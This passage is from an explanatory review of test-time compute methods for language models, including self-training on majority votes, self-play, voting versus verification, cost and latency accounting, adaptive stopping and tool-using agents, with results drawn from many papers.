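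This method beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though often by only a point or two. The largest gain for the 1.5B mathematics model was on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, equivalent to one and a half of the 30 problems. With a checker that couldn't run code, accuracy reached 18.3%, so running the code contributed about half of the gain. The method needs a competent checker. With a 0.5-billion-parameter checker, average accuracy fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, because the checker often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to test.

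The check changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems but only 5.4% of AIME problems, although wrong majorities are much more common on AIME. Code can recompute a sum, but the problem must first be translated correctly into code, which is more difficult for hard problems.

TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6% on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Adding a logic solver to the vote raised accuracy to 78.5%. The solver can work out such a puzzle fully once a model has translated it into formal logic, so training on this vote is close to training with true labels.

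**Rewording the question.** *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model reword each question and train on the new versions as well. Some updates use a separate vote for each version, and others pool the votes. The average score over four benchmarks was 1.4 to 7.5 points higher than with TTRL, depending on the model.

Rewording a question can expose a mistake that the old wording caused, just as shuffling the answer options can expose position bias. But the same model writes the new versions, and its instructions include the majority answer. If the majority answer is that the cyclist's stops are 40 miles apart, the model could easily write a version that omits the last 15 miles, which would make 40 correct. The filters check only the length of the new question and how divided the first vote was.

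On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, TTRL scored 85.0%, pooling votes across versions scored 86.4%, and voting on each version separately scored 88.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on more varied questions. Co-Reward, an earlier method that compares votes across rewordings, beat TTRL in only two of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations.

**Weighting by confidence.** SCOPE, from another paper called *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, weights votes by the model's confidence in its steps. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it raised the average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. It did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average went from 42.3% to 42.0%. Rewarding confidence directly, with no vote, is much riskier. RENT, which does this, collapsed in 11 of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations,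 compared with three for TTRL.

**Training more cautiously.** Other remedies try to keep training from destroying the evidence in the samples, without adding new evidence. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. If the samples were once unanimous on a question and the majority later changes, they retrain the model on the old solutions. On MMLU-Pro, this left the smallest model at 45.3% instead of 10.9%. They report matching or beating the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations, but every method collapsed in two of those 24, both on AIME 2025.

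Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changed since the last step. It rises while the votes are unsettled and drops before accuracy visibly falls. While a question's answer keeps flipping, their system reduces the reward and gives a little credit to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on questions that were contested but have since settled. Average accuracy was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with TTRL. The flip rate falls in the same way when the votes settle on right answers, so it can show when the votes are settling but not whether the majority answer is correct.

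**Stopping early.** If accuracy rises and then falls, one fix is to stop training at the peak. In the idealised example, stopping after one update leaves the right answer at 20% instead of 9%, which limits the damage but doesn't undo it. Agreement keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. A small set of labelled questions would show when accuracy starts to fall, but the method would then depend on labels.

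### When the model also sets the problems

TTRL still needs someone to supply the questions. In self-play, one copy of a model writes the problems and another solves them, so training could in principle continue without human-written problems. The outcome depends on who or what judges whether the solutions are right.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give that job to Python. The model, acting as proposer, writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Acting as solver, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. Python checks the answer. If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts at a task, the proposer's reward is

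$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved four times gets 0.5.

R-Zero, also from 2025, has a challenger that writes questions and a solver that trains on its own majority answers, as in TTRL. According to He and colleagues, the challenger gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence in its answer is near 50%, and it gets a penalty for repetitive questions.

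Suppose the question is the sum of the even numbers from 1 to 10. Half of the solver's samples leave out the 10 and answer 20, while 30% correctly answer 30. R-Zero takes 20 as the label, rewards the solver for that wrong answer, and gives the challenger the full reward for a question of the right difficulty. In Absolute Zero, Python returns 30, so the correct samples are rewarded and the proposer gets a reward of 0.7. R-Zero trains its challenger to write questions that divide the solver's samples, and the majority answer is often least reliable on those questions.

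Python can check only tasks written as programs, but training on these tasks also improved the models' mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report average gains on mathematics benchmarks of 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15.2 for a version specialized in code. Larger models gained more overall: code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. As with TTRL, some of these gains may come from learning to finish and format answers.

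R-Zero's scoring can cover any question with a short answer, including those no program can check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training.

The source of the verdict also seems to affect how long the gains last. He and colleagues group R-Zero's reward with TTRL's, and the models they trained with methods from that group all eventually declined. In their preliminary experiments on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, models trained with self-verification kept improving in accuracy and did not collapse.

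## What the methods cost and what equal-cost comparisons show

Voting, checking and tree search use extra computation each time the model answers a question, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later question. One method may score higher than another only because it used more computation, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount.

### Four ways to count

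Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, count a budget in model calls, tokens or money. Companies usually charge for a model by the token, so the price is

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where $n_I$ is the number of tokens the model reads, $n_O$ is the number it writes, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the prices per token. If one request asks for several samples, the prompt counts only once. The number of calls is easy to predict, but it treats a one-line verdict and a ten-page proof as equal. Waiting time is a fourth measure, and it depends on which calls can run at the same time.

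Any count has to include the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use a simple formula for a model that checks its own solutions. If it writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. With $\lambda = 1$, 16 solutions with three checks each cost as much as 64 solutions without checks.

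The next table shows four ways to divide 64,000 written tokens. It assumes a 500-token question, a speed of 50 tokens per second for each call, and enough hardware to run all independent calls at once. The assumed prices are $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

| Plan | Calls | Tokens read | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 samples of 1,000 tokens | 64 | 500 | $0.64 | 20 s |
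| 16 such samples, three checks each | 64 | 24,500 | $0.69 | 40 s |
| 4 chains of 16,000 tokens | 4 | 500 | $0.64 | 320 s |
| Tree search, 32 rollouts of four 500-token steps | 128 | 160,000 | $0.96 | 1,280 s |

Tree search is slow because each rollout uses the scores of earlier ones to choose its branches. A program can run several rollouts at once, but each then has less information to go on. Tree search also reads the most, since every call includes the path so far. (rStar's 367,000 tokens per question would be nearly six of these budgets.)

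The most accurate plan depends on the question and the checker. If a model answers a question correctly in 35% of its samples and gives one particular wrong answer in 45%, a vote over 64 samples is right about 18% of the time. On the same question, if each check independently accepts a right solution 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, choosing the solution with the most approvals out of 16 is right about 90% of the time. On an easier question, with 60% of samples right and 20% sharing one wrong answer, the vote is almost always right, and choosing by approvals is right about 97% of the time. Iyengar's measurements showed that real verdicts are less independent than this, so the 90% is optimistic.

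### Waiting for the slowest sample

The method that uses tokens most efficiently may not be the fastest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, ran s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on MATH-500. A single longer chain used tokens more efficiently than a vote among several chains, but the vote could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. Commercial products such as Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, both from 2025, also make this tradeoff, using extra computation to reason about one question in parallel.

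In practice, parallel samples lengthen the wait. *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) timed votes by two reasoning models on GPQA Diamond. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, a single chain took 112 seconds. A vote used about 60 times as many tokens and took 536 seconds, almost five times as long. For QwQ-32B, a vote used about 15 times as many tokens as a single chain and took twice as long.

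Part of the delay comes from waiting for the longest chain, which can be six times as long as the shortest correct one, and part comes from the chains sharing one processor's memory. Hong and colleagues shorten the wait by comparing the chains while the model is still writing them and stopping one when two contain nearly identical passages. For the 14B model, this cut the wait to 296 seconds and the number of tokens by a third, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.5%.

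### Small gains on nearly solved benchmarks

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that drawing many samples has become wasteful as models have improved. On HotPotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gained 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250, from 20 samples while using about 20 times the tokens. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

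The MATH-500 result is largely a ceiling effect, a possibility that Loo acknowledges. No method could have added more than 2 points. Three samples removed three fifths of the errors, and 15 samples removed four fifths, adding 1.6 points. But with 15 samples, each additional right answer required 875 extra samples.

Loo also found that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to stray errors in the extra samples, but such errors are very unlikely to win a plain vote on a question that the model nearly always gets right. Instead of counting votes, Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer. The decline may come from the second model having more text to compare, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with Universal Self-Consistency, or from chance.

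Voting still helps newer models on questions that they often get wrong. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, drew five samples per AIME 2025 problem from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. A randomly chosen sample was right 76.3% of the time and the vote was right 85.4% of the time. A perfect selector would have scored 91.0%. Voting took the least compute of the selection methods tested, and it scored higher than both a language model judging the same samples (at most 82.9%) and three trained reward models (about 80%).

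Mehta also found no benefit from using more than five samples. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-5.2 scored 78% with one sample, 90% with five and 86% with 20. Gemini 3 Flash scored 81%, 86% and 83%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98%, 99% and 98%. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the number of comparisons.

The choice of model affected the price more. Mehta estimates that the experiment cost $2 with DeepSeek, $15 with GPT-5.2 and $50 with Claude Opus 4.5. A single DeepSeek answer was more accurate than a 20-sample vote from any of the other models, although problems with extracting answers may have lowered the other models' scores.

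### Stopping once the vote is settled

A fixed number of samples wastes computation on questions where the first few already agree. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws samples until the leading answer is unlikely to lose. In the form that Feng and colleagues give, if the top two answers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, sampling stops when

$$\int_0^{1/2} \text{Beta}(x;\, n_1+1,\, n_2+1)\, dx < \tau$$

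The integral is the probability, given the votes so far, that the runner-up is really the more common of the two. With a threshold $\tau$ of 5%, sampling stops at four votes to none (3.1%) or six to one (3.5%). At 12 to 8 the probability is still 19%, so sampling continues.

Close votes are expensive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, show that when the top two answers are nearly tied, halving the gap between their probabilities requires about four times as many samples. With a limited budget for a whole set of questions, the closest votes may not be worth settling at all. Feng and colleagues derive the best division for a typical dataset when the margin $m$ of every question is known:

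$$x_m = \frac{\ln(m/\lambda)}{m} \quad \text{if } m \ge \lambda, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a cutoff that depends on the budget. It is unrelated to the length ratio that $\lambda$ stood for earlier. With a cutoff of 0.01, a question with a margin of 0.5 gets about 8 samples, one with 0.1 gets 23, and one with 0.03 gets 37. A question with a margin below 0.01 gets none, because the same samples help more on other questions.

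Nobody knows the margins in advance, so practical methods estimate them during sampling. *PETS* estimates each question's properties in a warm-up stage and then divides up the budget. Blend-ASC, Feng and colleagues' method, gives each new sample to the question whose vote is least settled. It starts with Adaptive-Consistency's measure of certainty and gradually shifts to a more cautious one. It also stops sampling a question that has had more than 16 times the average number of samples.

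The reported savings are large but depend on the conditions:

- Adaptive-Consistency used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with an accuracy loss below 0.1%, according to Loo.
- Blend-ASC matched a 64-sample vote with 6.8 times fewer samples on average at temperature 0.8. At temperature 1.0, the saving was only 3.1 times.
- Best-of-∞, Komiyama and colleagues' method, also allows for answers that have not appeared yet. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of 3 samples matched a fixed 10, and about 10 matched a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the questions on which it stops early tend to have short solutions.
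- ReASC, from Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, accepts a single answer if the model was confident even in the least certain parts of its chain. Otherwise it draws more samples and gives confident ones extra weight. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, it cost about 70% less than a 16-sample vote at almost the same accuracy.

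Adaptive methods save the most on benchmarks with many easy questions. Adaptive-Consistency alone saved 62.5% on GSM8K, so most of ReASC's saving there doesn't come from its confidence measure. On Omni-Math, which is much harder, ReASC saved only 22% to 31% with three small models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using more information from each one. At the end of a chain, a model might give the four options probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. Their method uses all four numbers, whereas an ordinary vote records only the option drawn. On a multiple-choice benchmark, it needed 46% to 96% fewer chains than rules that use only the answers. The advantage disappears if the model is almost certain of one option at the end of every chain, because the probabilities then contain no more information than a vote. Bahuguna found this near-certainty in Qwen2.5-7B,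 so the reduction may be much smaller for models that reason at length before answering.

Stopping early can also make the user wait longer, because each batch of samples can't start until the previous one finishes. In Hong and colleagues' test with the 14B model, sampling in batches with a stopping rule cut token use from 421,000 to 262,000 but increased the wait from 536 to 876 seconds.

These savings don't make the winning answer more likely to be right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, Adaptive-Consistency with a 5% threshold will stop after four samples and return that answer about two times in three. Feng and colleagues measured Blend-ASC's savings only on aligned questions, where the model's most common answer is correct.

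### Voting against more elaborate methods

Wang, Jain and colleagues gave several methods from 2023 the same limit of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. One comparison used GPT-3.5 to test voting, a three-round debate among six copies of the model, and Reflexion, in which the model criticizes its failed attempt and tries again. Voting usually did best across five benchmarks, except on HotPotQA, where it did about as well as the others.

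The debate's first round produces six independent answers, so up to that point it is the same as a vote. In later rounds, each copy of the model reads the others' answers, which uses many more tokens and makes the new answers less varied. Using those tokens for more independent samples would have added new attempts instead.

Tree of Thoughts was a partial exception. With GPT-4 on Game of 24, it beat voting by a wide margin at equal cost, because voting's accuracy levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, it did much worse than voting. On ordinary mathematics, Cinquin and colleagues found no significant gain from tree search over best-of-8.

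The best method also varies with the question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that adjusting the method to each question's difficulty used computation more than four times as efficiently as best-of-N. At equal computation, a small model could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

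*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. The best strategy depended heavily on the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so the result reflects both the small model and the reward model used with it.

### Solving more or checking more

Singhi and colleagues compared voting with checking on 128 problems from the MATH collection. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a version of it trained on checks written by GPT-4o judged each solution up to 32 times. Checking matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each check could be twice as long as a solution. By their formula, a solution with 32 checks takes $1 + 2 \times 32 = 65$ times as much computation as one without.

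With the checks included, this method needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on AIME 2025, checking needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%.

These multiples compare checking with the least computation voting needed to reach its best score, which took around 128 solutions. More votes beyond that point add nothing, so anyone with more computation available does better to use some of it for checks. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the Llama model's score, though it used 256 times the computation.

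The quality of the checker strongly affects how much computation is needed. The trained checker needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model with only a checking prompt. For the trained version, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the computation budget. If the budget grows tenfold, it should therefore be spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

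In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-verification beat voting but generated up to 50 verdicts on each solution. By the same accounting, it used up to 51 times as much compute as the vote, if a verdict is as long as a solution.

### More chains or longer ones

A reasoning model can also use its compute budget on one long chain. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, drew five solutions per question from several open reasoning models, including QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. When a model solved a question in some attempts but not others, its correct solutions were shorter on average than its incorrect ones.

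This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model that has made a mistake may keep writing because it is stuck. In a second experiment that tested length more directly, Zeng and colleagues removed the final answer from each solution and made the model continue from the word "Wait" or "Alternatively", up to 40 times. On AIME problems, QwQ and the smallest R1 model became steadily less accurate. The larger R1 models and LIMO, another reasoning model, improved at first and then fluctuated. Fewer than 10% of solutions changed from wrong to right.

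Sampling solutions in parallel gave QwQ and R1 better coverage than extending their solutions did. To choose among the samples, Zeng and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to answers reached by many solutions and by short ones, and it beat an ordinary vote.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who found longer chains more efficient per token. But their chains were between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens long, and a low limit can cut off a solution. Zeng and colleagues also found that limits below 16,000 tokens hurt accuracy on AIME, while higher limits helped little. Their continuation experiment instead made models keep going after they would have stopped. It therefore seems best to let each chain finish and use the remaining tokens for more chains. For a reasoning model on hard problems, the four long chains in the 64,000-token example could easily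 beat the 64 short ones, most of which would end without an answer.

### Agents that use tools

An extra sample uses more tokens when the model has to search for documents or run other tools, because the model repeats those actions and rereads their results on each attempt. Simhadri (2026) measured this in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotPotQA, GSM8K and FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against evidence. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question.

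| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One attempt, then a review | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Vote over three attempts | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Model combines three attempts | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Retries until the label matches | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

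The last row is not a fair comparison because the program used the known answer to decide when to stop, as in the early self-correction experiments.

Compared with one attempt, the vote on HotPotQA used about 306,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, while the review on GSM8K used about 10,000. The review works from the finished attempt without any new searches, so it can fix a mistake in the reasoning but can't find a missing document. Its gain on GSM8K may also partly reflect a weak starting point. The starting accuracy of 75.7% is low for a model of this generation, and the agent format may have made the model miss some questions it could otherwise have got right.

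Simhadri also plots accuracy against a total token budget, but calculates these curves after the runs, counting the questions that used the fewest tokens first. An agent working under a real limit would not know in advance which questions those were, so it would probably solve fewer questions with the same number of tokens.
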